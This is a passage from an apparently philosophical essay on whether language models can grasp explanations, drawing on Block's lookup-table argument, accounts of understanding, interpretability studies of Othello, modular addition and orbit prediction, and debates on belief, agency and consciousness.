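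Behavior is most informative about the ability to handle new cases, because a tester can keep the answers secret and ask many questions. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a domain as being able to answer the questions about it satisfactorily. Nobody can ask all of them, but a random sample can give high confidence. If a system gets 5 percent of the questions in a domain wrong, 59 random questions have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one mistake. Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is compatible, by a standard formula, with a true success rate from about 90 percent to almost 100. That range applies only to problems of the same kind, and the 50 problems weren't a random sample of physics, because the organizers mostly recruited experts they knew.

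Correct answers to what-if questions establish that a system is reliable over the range of changes tested, but they don't identify the explanation behind the answers, as the trials with drag show. To distinguish two explanations, the tester has to find a question to which they imply different answers. For example, two laws of drag might give almost the same result at ordinary speeds but very different results at ten times those speeds.

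A correct explanation is weak evidence by itself, since a model may have read it many times during training. *Understanding Understanding* suggests that an explanation can still take the place of many further questions. If Maria states her rule about knocks and full cups, for example, she has in effect said what would happen in every case it covers. But this works only if her answers would follow the rule. The models that could define a rhyme scheme but not produce one didn't follow the rule they stated, so a tester should ask for the explanation and then ask questions that it settles.

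It is easy to score whether a model recognizes instances of a property, but Strevens's beginner could also score perfectly by using the list of thrimes. On his final account, it matters whether the model recognizes instances through whatever lets it think about the property, and correct classifications can't show whether it does, however many there are.

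## Whether it matters how correct answers are produced

A person or machine that looks up answers in a long enough list can perform as well as someone who understands. Ben could answer 231 questions about spilled coffee from such a list, and the philosopher Ned Block imagined a list that covers anything a person could type in an hour. If a machine that only looks up its answers grasps nothing, then grasp depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

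### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast. When someone types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on.

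This machine could correctly answer questions about why the boy's house burned down and whether a newer circuit breaker would have prevented the fire. It would even seem to learn, because if someone typed in a new explanation and then asked about it, the machine's list would contain a sensible reply. So it seems to have all six abilities that Hills describes.

Block says a machine that looks up its replies in a stored list has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays.

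Block argues against the view that intelligence, by which he means thought or reason, is just a capacity for sensible conversation. Michael Dummett had defended a similar view. He held that if a robot behaved like a human speaker in the ways that matter, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge of the language, even if its mechanisms were entirely different.

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is a similar thought experiment. A man who knows only English sits in a room with an enormous rule-book that tells him what Chinese to send out in response to the Chinese that comes in. Searle says the man doesn't understand Chinese, however good the replies are. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a common answer to Searle, which is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the man and the book together do understand Chinese.

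Searle meant his argument to apply to every computer program, whereas Block objects only to one way of producing answers. Learning that a program is well organized inside might therefore change the mind of someone who agrees only with Block, but not of someone who agrees with Searle.

### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens is

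50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10¹⁴ entries. Most of these strings are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help enough. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ English sentences of 20 words make sense, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences.

Block answers that the lookup machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The same answer works against the claim that grasping an explanation consists in having certain abilities. If it does, then anything with those abilities grasps the explanation, including a lookup machine in a universe large enough to hold one.

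The calculation is more useful for thinking about real systems. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers can't hold a lookup table with 10⁹⁴ entries, so if it reliably answers new questions on a wide range of subjects, it can't be looking up every answer. A defender of the ability account might therefore add that abilities count only if the system avoids a search that grows explosively with the length of the task. Block points out that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system.

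The calculation also doesn't rule out tables for narrow subjects. Ben's list would fit on a few sheets of paper. A real system could contain many such lists, along with rules of thumb that cover slightly more cases.

### Adding a condition about internal organization

A middle position between Block's opponents and Searle is that grasp consists of reliable inferential ability plus the right internal organization. Block doesn't specify that organization. He says only that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, and that he wishes he could say more about it. He does think something can be intelligent without working as people do. If Martians traded with us and contributed to our journals, he says, it would be chauvinism to conclude that they aren't intelligent because psychologists found that their minds worked quite differently from ours.

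Freeborn gives a fuller account, intended for machines as well as people. A system understands some property of a thing to the extent that:

- it contains a model of the thing that is good enough for the purpose;
- the model tracks the property without memorizing it;
- stable links connect the parts of the model to the thing;
- the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

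Freeborn suggests two tests for memorization. One is to change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the color of the coffee cup, and see whether the answer stays the same. The other is to ask whether the amount of stored information grows with the number of cases. Ben needs another entry for each new case, while Maria's rule stays the same length. (Wilkenfeld's idea of compression here becomes a requirement on the inside of a system.)

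Neither test is enough alone. A complete table would pass the first, since it would list the right answers for cups of every color. A program that identifies cows by the grass behind them could pass the second, since its rule is short and often works, but the grass has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow.

The best argument for the condition is that it explains the difference between Maria and Ben. Maria's answers are right because something in her mind reflects what the spill depends on, while Ben's are right because somebody else worked them out. The condition is also useful in practice, because if we know that a system uses Maria's rule, we know what answer it will give for a 7.3-newton knock. A high score on 200 questions only gives us reason to expect more correct answers.

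But this practical argument can also count against the condition. If we care about internal organization because it predicts how a system will perform in untested cases, then perhaps only the performance matters, and the organization is just evidence of it. Avigad holds that an account of mathematical understanding should describe the abilities people use in mathematical thinking and reasoning. Someone who agrees could add that our intuitions about a machine larger than the universe are weak evidence.

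It is also hard to say which kinds of organization are right. Block describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in his body. It isn't a lookup table, and it could keep up the imitation for years. Block thinks it arguably isn't intelligent, because when the person does philosophy, the computer only works out where his particles go. Someone might reply that if the person has a mental model of an electrical circuit, the simulation contains that model too. Freeborn's conditions don't clearly settle which view is right.

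The condition is most plausible if we tie it to a particular explanation. A system would then grasp why the coffee spilled only if it answers as it does because something inside it reflects how the spill depended on the force and the fill level. This version allows for Martians, excludes the table, and describes something researchers can look for.

### Three levels of understanding in language models

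Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings from this field to argue that language models have internal structures comparable to some of those behind human understanding. They start from the idea that understanding consists in seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model connects.

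| Level | What the model connects | Structure inside the model | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, or a record that changes with events | A game of Othello |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A circuit, or part of a network that carries out a reusable calculation | Addition on a circle |

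Each unit in a layer of the network responds to an input with some strength. The list of these strengths gives a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a feature is a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the more strongly the model represents its input as involving the bridge.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it responded most strongly only when the input was about that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its own physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects the model's output as well as responding to its input. This bears on Strevens's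 requirement that people recognize a thing through whatever lets them think about it, a requirement that the beginner with the list of thrimes doesn't meet. However, researchers still debate how reliably sparse autoencoders, their usual tool for finding features, pick out the ones a model uses.

At the second level, the model's learned weights link features to one another. For example, they might link the bridge to being in San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz count this as a form of understanding, but a single stored link is more like an entry on Ben's list than Maria's rule.

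Their better example concerns Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves. It learned to produce legal moves even in games that began with an opening left out of its training, and those games made up a quarter of all possible games. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes were almost always right when they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". When the researchers changed the model's internal record of a disc, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

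This is close to Grimm's picture of moving a lever and watching the other parts respond. Beckmann and Queloz warn that Othello is a small, closed world. Even there, during the last few moves of a game, the network seemed to rely less on its record of the board.

### How a small network adds on a circle

For the third level, Beckmann and Queloz describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle, as we add hours on a clock. The circle has 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The complete addition table has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and the network could have memorized the ones it saw in training.

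At first it did. It soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. The researchers worked out what it was then doing:

1. It turns each number into an angle. One position is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees.
2. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give a point on the circle.
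3. It combines the two points with the standard formulas for adding angles, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Here this gives 0.75, the cosine of 401.4 degrees. That is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13.
4. It scores every possible answer by turning back from this point by the answer's own angle. The score is the cosine of whatever angle remains, so the right answer scores 1.

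The network never has to subtract 113, because going past 360 degrees does that automatically. But one circle isn't precise enough, because 14 scores 0.998, almost as high as 13. The network therefore makes the same calculation on several circles at once, and on some of them the numbers go round many times faster. The next table shows how this helps, using two speeds chosen for illustration.

| Possible answer | Score at normal speed | Score at 50 times the speed | Total |
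|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.935 | 0.063 |
| 22 | 0.877 | 0.994 | 1.871 |

The fast circle rules out 14, but 22 scores almost 1 on it and lower on the slow circle. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle. The real network uses five speeds.

Nanda and colleagues also switched off parts of the network at various points in training to see how well it did with only the memorized answers or only the circuit. They found that the network first memorized answers, then built the circuit while it still had them, and finally lost them. The change from memorized answers to the circuit happened only when training penalized large weights, which favors simple solutions.

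This is good evidence that a network can replace a list with a rule. Beckmann and Queloz go further and say that the circuit functionally satisfies the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, including the inferential abilities that Hills requires. That seems too generous. The network can't explain anything, and because it has learned only one circle, it can't compute 55 + 71 on a circle with 114 positions. Someone who grasped why the answer is 13 on the original circle would see immediately that it is 12 on the larger one.

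### Rules and shortcuts working in parallel

Language models are much less tidy than this network. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms, including memorized text, rough rules of thumb and general circuits, with little central control. For instance, when a version of Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated that the sum was around 92 while others computed its last digit, and together these gave 95.

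Such a mixture isn't always a sign of poor grasp. If one mechanism correctly places a sum between 88 and 97 and another finds that it ends in 5, the sum can only be 95. Each mechanism tracks something the answer depends on, and people check sums in much the same way.

A mechanism that tracks something irrelevant can lead a model to wrong answers. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the subject matter can override it. When that happens, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions", than one with the same kind of logic about apples and fruit.

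Other researchers have tried to separate the mechanisms models use for recitation from those they use for reasoning. When they removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs, it became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. So a model that recites a great deal may also have general abilities that don't depend on recitation.

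### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known evidence that a model can predict well without the right principle comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

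According to Newton, the force between a sun and a planet is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force and had it predict the force in other cases. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine involving a mass, and not on distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time, so the test was fair in that respect.

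Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello. After further training to reproduce the whole board, a network often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the right set of legal moves. It seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments with probes, because a network can represent something well enough for one task without being able to use it for another.

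Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) got mostly poor results on a small version of the orbit test. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to guess which law was relevant, and their failures may not be a sign of potemkin understanding.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were next to each other. It learned this poorly, and without an accurate distance between a planet and its sun, a network can't calculate the force between them.

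Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates, with some noise added in training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. In principle, two are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's present motion, and the last adds the sun's pull. With more positions, a network can use Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. It can fit an ellipse to the past positions and follow the curve. Liu and colleagues used probes to see which quantities they could read from each network.

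| Past positions available | How well probes could read the force (*R*²) | How well probes could read the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The same kind of network therefore learned something like Newton's method or something like Kepler's, depending on how much of the past it could use. The Keplerian network made better predictions, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. So a test of predictions alone would have favored the Keplerian network, even though its explanation was shallower.

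In these simulations the sun always had the same mass, so they can't show that a network learned how the force depends on mass. Also, probes show only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it.

The experiment also creates a difficulty for the middle position, because an ellipse is a compact model too. We can use it to predict where a planet will be next month, but not what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy. So for a compact model to count as grasp, it has to model the dependence that the explanation is about.

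### Telling a principle from a collection of shortcuts

Together, these studies suggest what would count as evidence that a system's answers come from a grasped principle:

1. Its answers change when something relevant changes and stay the same when something irrelevant does, including in unfamiliar cases.
2. Researchers can find a structure inside it that corresponds to the principle.
3. Altering this structure changes the answers in the way the principle predicts, and removing it makes them worse.
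4. The same structure is at work when the system predicts, explains and answers what-if questions.

Suppose a model has learned Maria's rule that coffee spills when a cup is at least 80 percent full and the knock is at least 6 newtons. If researchers found where the model represents the 6 and changed it to 8, its answer about a 7-newton knock to a cup that is 90 percent full should change from "yes" to "no". Its answers about knocks of 4 and 15 newtons should stay the same. If someone then asked the model why a 7-newton knock hadn't spilled the coffee, it should say that the knock was too weak. In a model that had only memorized Ben's list, changing one entry would change only one answer.

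No study described here meets all four conditions for a language model that explains something. The addition network comes closest to meeting the second and third, but it does only one task. The evidence could also differ between questions, since a model might use a principle for some questions about spills and a shortcut for others.

### Whether people would always pass

People often don't work from principles either. Freeborn points out that a physicist who catches a ball isn't solving Newton's equations. She probably relies on many overlapping regularities, and would probably miss the ball on the moon. Freeborn still counts this as a kind of understanding, though it falls short of the scientific ideal, in which a few explicit principles cover many cases.

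An adult asked for 7 × 8 usually just remembers that it is 56. We still credit her with grasping multiplication, because she could also add up seven eights. So requiring every answer to come from the principle that multiplication is repeated addition would be too strict. It is enough if a person knows the principle and can fall back on it when her memory fails or a shortcut gives an odd result.

Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from language models here because people, who also use shortcuts, can override them and look for simpler explanations that cover more. That is true of people at their best, but the Korean physics students kept many mistaken ideas about forces despite their practice. If a model fails to grasp an argument's validity whenever it judges the argument by its subject matter instead of its logic, then by the same standard a student who knows Newton's laws but believes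 that an upward force carries the ball hasn't fully grasped why the ball rises and falls.

We also have much less evidence about what happens inside people than inside machines. Nobody can change the 6 in Maria's head to an 8 and see which of her answers change. We credit her with the rule because she can state it, applies it correctly in new cases and makes the sorts of mistakes we would expect from someone using it. We usually lack the third kind of evidence for a machine, because machines can go wrong in ways that people don't. That is a good reason to look inside a machine before relying on its answers, even for someone who thinks grasp is only a matter of abilities.

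## Which accounts a language model without consciousness could satisfy

If language models have no phenomenal consciousness, the phenomenal account excludes them. It is the only main account that clearly requires consciousness. But a model would still have to meet the requirements of the other accounts, and some of those may depend on consciousness.

| Account | What grasp requires | Is consciousness required? | What else might exclude a model |
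|---|---|---|---|
| Modal account | Anticipating how the outcome would vary | Only if "seeing" a dependence is an experience | Wrong answers in unfamiliar cases |
| Hills's cognitive control | Six abilities, with a correct judgment about the reason | No | Lack of belief or agency |
| De Regt's intelligibility | Skill in using a theory | No | Not being one of the scientists whose skills count |
| Wilkenfeld's compression | A short, accurate description that generates more information | No | Reliance on memorized answers |
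| Recognition account | Recognizing things unaided, through whatever lets one think about them | No | Dependence on other people's descriptions |
| Deflationary account | Enough explanatory knowledge of the right quality | No | Lack of belief |
| Phenomenal account | Experiences of the content, or dispositions to have them | Yes | |

Performance tests and studies of internal mechanisms give direct evidence of whether a model satisfies the modal and compression accounts. A model that answers what-if questions correctly in new cases does what Grimm described in 2010, and a network that replaces memorized sums with a general method has compressed them in roughly Wilkenfeld's sense. Belief, choice, scientific skill and unaided recognition need separate discussion because a high test score doesn't show that a model has them.

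### Whether models believe anything

Khalifa and Sliwa explain grasp as knowledge, and Hills requires a correct judgment about the reason. Chen and colleagues point out that knowledge accounts don't extend easily to machines, because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief and it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge with how language model researchers use the word, and found inconsistencies and gaps.

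One reason to doubt that language models have beliefs is that they may answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. Someone who believes that yeast is alive will usually say so however we word the question, and will act on that belief when she bakes. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that language models have internal representations, but Millière and Buckner report that the instability of models' answers makes it debatable whether these representations amount to beliefs.

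*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. Researchers might think they have found the state a model uses to mark claims as true.

- **Accuracy:** the state should usually mark true claims as true, including the claim that yeast is alive.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "yeast is alive" as true, it should mark "yeast is not alive" as false.
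- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read the state in the same way for claims about baking, history or physics.
- **Use:** the model's answers should depend on the state.

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier methods failed the second condition. Probes that had learned to pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes may have learned to detect something else, such as whether a sentence sounds like Wikipedia. This shows that the probes were bad at finding beliefs in the models, but it doesn't show that the models had no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann also reject several arguments that language models can't have beliefs, and treat the question as empirical.

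Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report better results. When they shifted a model's internal activity along the direction that a probe associated with truth, the model's behavior reliably changed, as the use condition requires. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subject areas, though coherence was only moderate. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider such methods too fragile to show whether a model has beliefs, and want researchers to ground claims about belief in behavior.

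Understanding-why doesn't require a complete and consistent set of beliefs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that models have unified beliefs, but a baker with contradictory opinions about politics can still believe that boiling water kills yeast. Researchers can test for such a belief one topic at a time, by checking whether a model keeps to the claim when the wording changes, uses it to answer related questions and relies on it when planning a recipe.

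Hills's account and the deflationary account both require belief, but neither seems to need a kind of belief that requires consciousness. Belief contributes a commitment that responds to evidence and guides further reasoning, and a state without experience might do the same. Some philosophers may hold that only conscious beings have beliefs. If they are right, both accounts exclude unconscious models unless such a state can take the place of belief.

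Khalifa's standard favors those who have compared rival explanations, so a model that absorbed an explanation from textbooks is more like the boy who trusts the fire chief. A model comes closer to this standard when it tests an explanation and rejects it, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in the brain experiment.

A deflationist could also drop the belief requirement. Chen and colleagues suggest extending knowledge accounts to other representations with similar causal or explanatory content. Budding, in *What do language models know when they know language?*, adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which a system can have without representing any rule explicitly. Whether it has such knowledge depends on the causal structure behind its responses. For example, a model might have tacit knowledge that heat kills microbes if a single internal factor explained its answers about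 both bread and yogurt. Budding finds promising but preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge, though the evidence concerns language rather than explanations of the world.

### Whether models infer and choose

Hills's list includes drawing conclusions, and some philosophers set a high standard for what counts as doing so. Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) presents its results as illustrating a related claim by Sambrotta, that language models follow statistical patterns instead of genuine norms of inference. If so, a model could print every conclusion that Nadia would draw about her loaf without inferring any of them.

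However, taking the premises to support the conclusion has to be something about how the thinker gets from one to the other. If it were just one more belief, Achilles and the tortoise could go on adding such beliefs forever. Millière and Buckner describe less demanding views, on which a system reasons if it applies general procedures to structured representations instead of repeating memorized associations. They find increasingly suggestive evidence that language models can do this "in principle, if not in practice".

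Hills also describes the abilities as ones "you can exercise if you choose", which seems to require agency. The phrase may mean only that the abilities serve the person's goals, so that Nadia can explain the flat loaf when a friend needs help. Patrick Butlin's account of agency, which Millière and Buckner summarize, fits this reading. For Butlin, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably qualify. By his account, only systems that acquire a coherent set of goals through learning have desires, so most current systems don't, because their designers specify their goals.

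If choosing requires desires, most models lack cognitive control. But that would be a strange reason to deny that they grasp an explanation, since an electrician who investigates only the fires her employer assigns understands them no less well than a colleague who picks her own cases.

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, makes a stronger case for the importance of agency. Stuart holds that practical understanding consists of skills that the agent is responsible for having. Spotting a tumor in an X-ray is a skill, which a doctor acquires through deliberate practice and can control. Simply seeing what is in front of you is an ability, and nobody praises you for it. Responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has no awareness of what a protein is, so in Stuart's view it has abilities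 but not skills. Since grasping a scientific explanation often takes conceptual skill, Stuart concludes that current AI systems can't have that kind of explanatory understanding either.

This explains why we praise the doctor for her diagnosis but not for her eyesight. But suppose two electricians trace faults equally well, one after ten years of hard practice and the other after picking it up effortlessly as a child. The first deserves more praise, but they seem to understand the fire equally well. Stuart allows for understanding without praise when a task is very easy, and the second electrician's case suggests that it is also possible when the task is hard.

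Stuart's argument that AI systems lack awareness is also doubtful. One premise is that algorithms are only rules for logical operations. But knowing the rules by which a network runs isn't enough to know everything it has learned to do, just as knowing the laws that govern neurons isn't enough to know what a person has learned. Stuart also argues that the symbols in an AI system aren't connected to real things, but acknowledges that this is controversial. In the end, Stuart relies on the majority view that current systems can't bear responsibility.

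### Whose skills make a theory intelligible

De Regt holds that a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills of particular scientists. If a language model is only an instrument, like a calculator, its skill doesn't count toward intelligibility. Stuart describes an intermediate possibility, in which a laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some practical understanding of protein folding. The program contributes abilities, and the scientists contribute skills and responsibility.

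De Regt seems willing to count machines as users of theories. He helped write the proposal to test humans and machines with the same kinds of questions, and Brain Inspired describes his kind of understanding as independent of subjective awareness. His definition mentions the value that scientists attach to a theory's qualities. A model could still satisfy that part if it only means that those qualities make the theory easier for scientists to use, since some theories may also be easier than others for a model to use.

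On de Regt's account, a theory could be intelligible to models but not to people. A model that has had plenty of practice with matrices might use Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics as easily as Schrödinger's. It might also use a theory so complicated that no person could tell, without calculating, what followed from it. The model could then understand a phenomenon through that theory, but people couldn't until someone put the theory into a form they could use.

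### Recognition from text, pictures and instruments

Strevens's account requires people to recognize things without help from others, and reading seems a poor way to learn to do that. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that models can't understand language because they would first have to understand the world, and they only read texts during training. Stevan Harnad similarly argued in 1990 that someone who tried to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone would go from one word to another without ever reaching the things they stand for.

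Some philosophers reply that people can refer to things they have never encountered. A child who has heard only a little about Napoleon can talk about him, because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to the man. A model trained on what people have written might belong to the same chain. But even if a model's word "yeast" refers to yeast, the model may not grasp what yeast is. The beginner's word "thrime" also refers to the right property, even though he has almost no idea what a thrime is.

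Strevens's requirement is easiest to meet in mathematics, where a model that has only processed text can work out for itself whether 95,369 is prime. With yeast, such a model is more like the scanners of particle photographs. Someone has to describe the contents of the jar to it, and a person who writes "beige foam that smells of beer" has already done much of the work of identifying the yeast.

A model that can process pictures is better placed. It may not need a camera, because Strevens treats sense organs and artificial detectors alike and requires only that people know how to use them. A woman who goes blind keeps her grasp of the things she used to recognize by sight, since she would still know how to use working eyes. An ancient Greek who could have worked out what a microscope was for, if he had found one, already had some grasp of the tiny things he speculated about. By this standard,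 a model can grasp what a dog is if it could use a camera to recognize dogs, even if it never has one.

Models that process only text may also be able to grasp many of the properties in scientific explanations, because instruments turn these properties into numbers. To check the insulation on a wire, for example, an electrician applies a voltage and reads the resistance from a meter. A model that knew which test to run and how to interpret the result could tell an apprentice where to attach the leads. A paralyzed electrician could do the same, and we wouldn't say that she no longer grasped what damaged insulation is. The apprentice does the manual work for her, whereas the scanners depended on physicists who knew how to produce the pictures.

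Chen and colleagues recommend specifying which system a claim is about, such as a trained model alone, a model with tools, or a model and a person working together. Strevens's question may have a different answer for each. The final version of Strevens's account adds that recognition must draw on whatever lets the thinker think about the thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Beckmann and Queloz describe is some evidence that a model can meet this condition.

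Explanations that mention experiences are harder for an unconscious model to grasp. If nobody can grasp what pain is without feeling it, such a model can't fully grasp why a woman with a migraine turns off the light. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that people may need to experience love to form an internal model of it, even if their understanding consists in the model and not in the experience. An unconscious system could then understand love only if it could acquire such a model some other way.

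### What the assumption about consciousness leaves open

On Bourget's account, an unconscious model grasps nothing, however good its explanations are. This conclusion assumes that the model is unconscious, so it is not evidence that models are unconscious.

Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. (In a survey of American adults, by contrast, 67 percent attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.) Some of these experts think consciousness depends on the specific workings of living bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious, but that language models lack features that leading theories require, such as certain feedback loops and a global workspace. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that deployed models aren't conscious because they have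 stopped learning, but allows that this doesn't rule out consciousness during training.

Adding feedback loops or continual learning to a language model might affect whether it is conscious if consciousness depends on how a system processes information, but not if consciousness requires a living body. A functional theory of consciousness would also make the rival accounts of grasp more similar. For example, if consciousness is just the wide availability of information within a system, a system that used one internal model of a circuit to explain the fire, answer the insurer and plan safer wiring would have much of what consciousness of the explanation requires. It would then be hard to keep assuming that the system was unconscious.

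Even if consciousness requires only a global workspace, Hills's and Bourget's accounts wouldn't coincide, because a system without a workspace could give the same answers as a system with one by using many separate shortcuts. If consciousness requires a living body, the accounts differ much more, because a machine could have every ability on Hills's list and grasp nothing in Bourget's sense.

In *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, Pepperell (2022) argues that human understanding involves consciousness, and that this partly explains why people outperformed machines at some tasks. This performance argument is weaker now because, if GPT-6 Astra is unconscious, its results in theoretical physics show that an unconscious system can solve research problems set by experts. Pepperell also suggests that consciousness may make human processing of meaning authentic, which test scores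 can neither support nor refute.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, distinguish the structure of meaning from conscious access to it, and argue that genuine understanding doesn't require that access. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness alone wouldn't give a model's outputs a meaning of their own, and that their apparent meaning depends on the people who interpret them. If both claims are right, finding out whether a model is conscious wouldn't settle whether it understands what it writes.

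### Whether the dispute is about a word

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. The first has found internal representations of anxiety's main features, the second cites excellent test results, the third examines the system's training and interactions, and the fourth considers whether it ever experiences anxiety. Unless they say what they mean by "understand", they will talk past one another.

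Other researchers distinguish several kinds of understanding. In their 2023 review of the debate over language models, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer called for a science of distinct modes of understanding and the strengths and limits of each. *Six misconceptions about large language models* separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. It denies only that models have human-like understanding.

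We can find out how much of a dispute is verbal by describing a case without the disputed word. Suppose Hills and Bourget agree that a language model correctly explains why the house burned down, answers new what-if questions about the fire, works from an internal model of the circuit, and has no experiences. If they still disagree about whether it "grasps" the explanation, they may not disagree about any further fact about the language model.

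Some disagreements would remain. Bourget thinks that people can reason with a proposition as they do only because they have it in consciousness, which is a claim about how minds work, not about what a word means. Whether models have stable beliefs is also a factual question. And philosophers can still disagree about which relation turns having an explanation into understanding-why.

The word "grasp" probably names at least two relations. The electrician can work out more about the fire than the boy can, but someone who finally grasps that life is short may not be able to work out anything new. A model without consciousness could have the first relation to an explanation without the second.

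### Trust, learning and credit

Someone deciding whether to trust an explanation needs to know whether it is correct and whether it will hold in the cases she cares about. Reliable answers in similar cases are evidence of this, and so is knowledge of how the system produces them. Conscious experience is not evidence of it, because an adviser can vividly imagine the wrong cause. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that accounts based on abilities suit AI systems that people use as tools, while accounts based on internal models may be better for systems that people study, for example to learn winning strategies in chess.

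A student has to grasp an explanation to learn from it, but the source of the explanation doesn't have to grasp it. She can learn from a textbook, for example, though a textbook can't answer a what-if question its author never thought of or work out which step she has missed. A model with the abilities on Hills's list could do both. Conscious experience may matter more when people want a companion or a therapist. Someone who is grieving might reasonably want to talk to a person who knows what grief is like, even if a machine could explain grief better.

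Agency matters most for credit, and Stuart's argument is more convincing about credit than about grasp. Stuart discusses a proposal by Khosrowi, Finn and Clark to divide credit according to several measures, including the relevance and originality of a contribution and the contributor's control and effort. An AI system may do well on relevance and badly on effort. Credit for a discovery also differs from credit for explaining it. Claude Fable could deserve credit for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture even if it had no grasp of why the map works.
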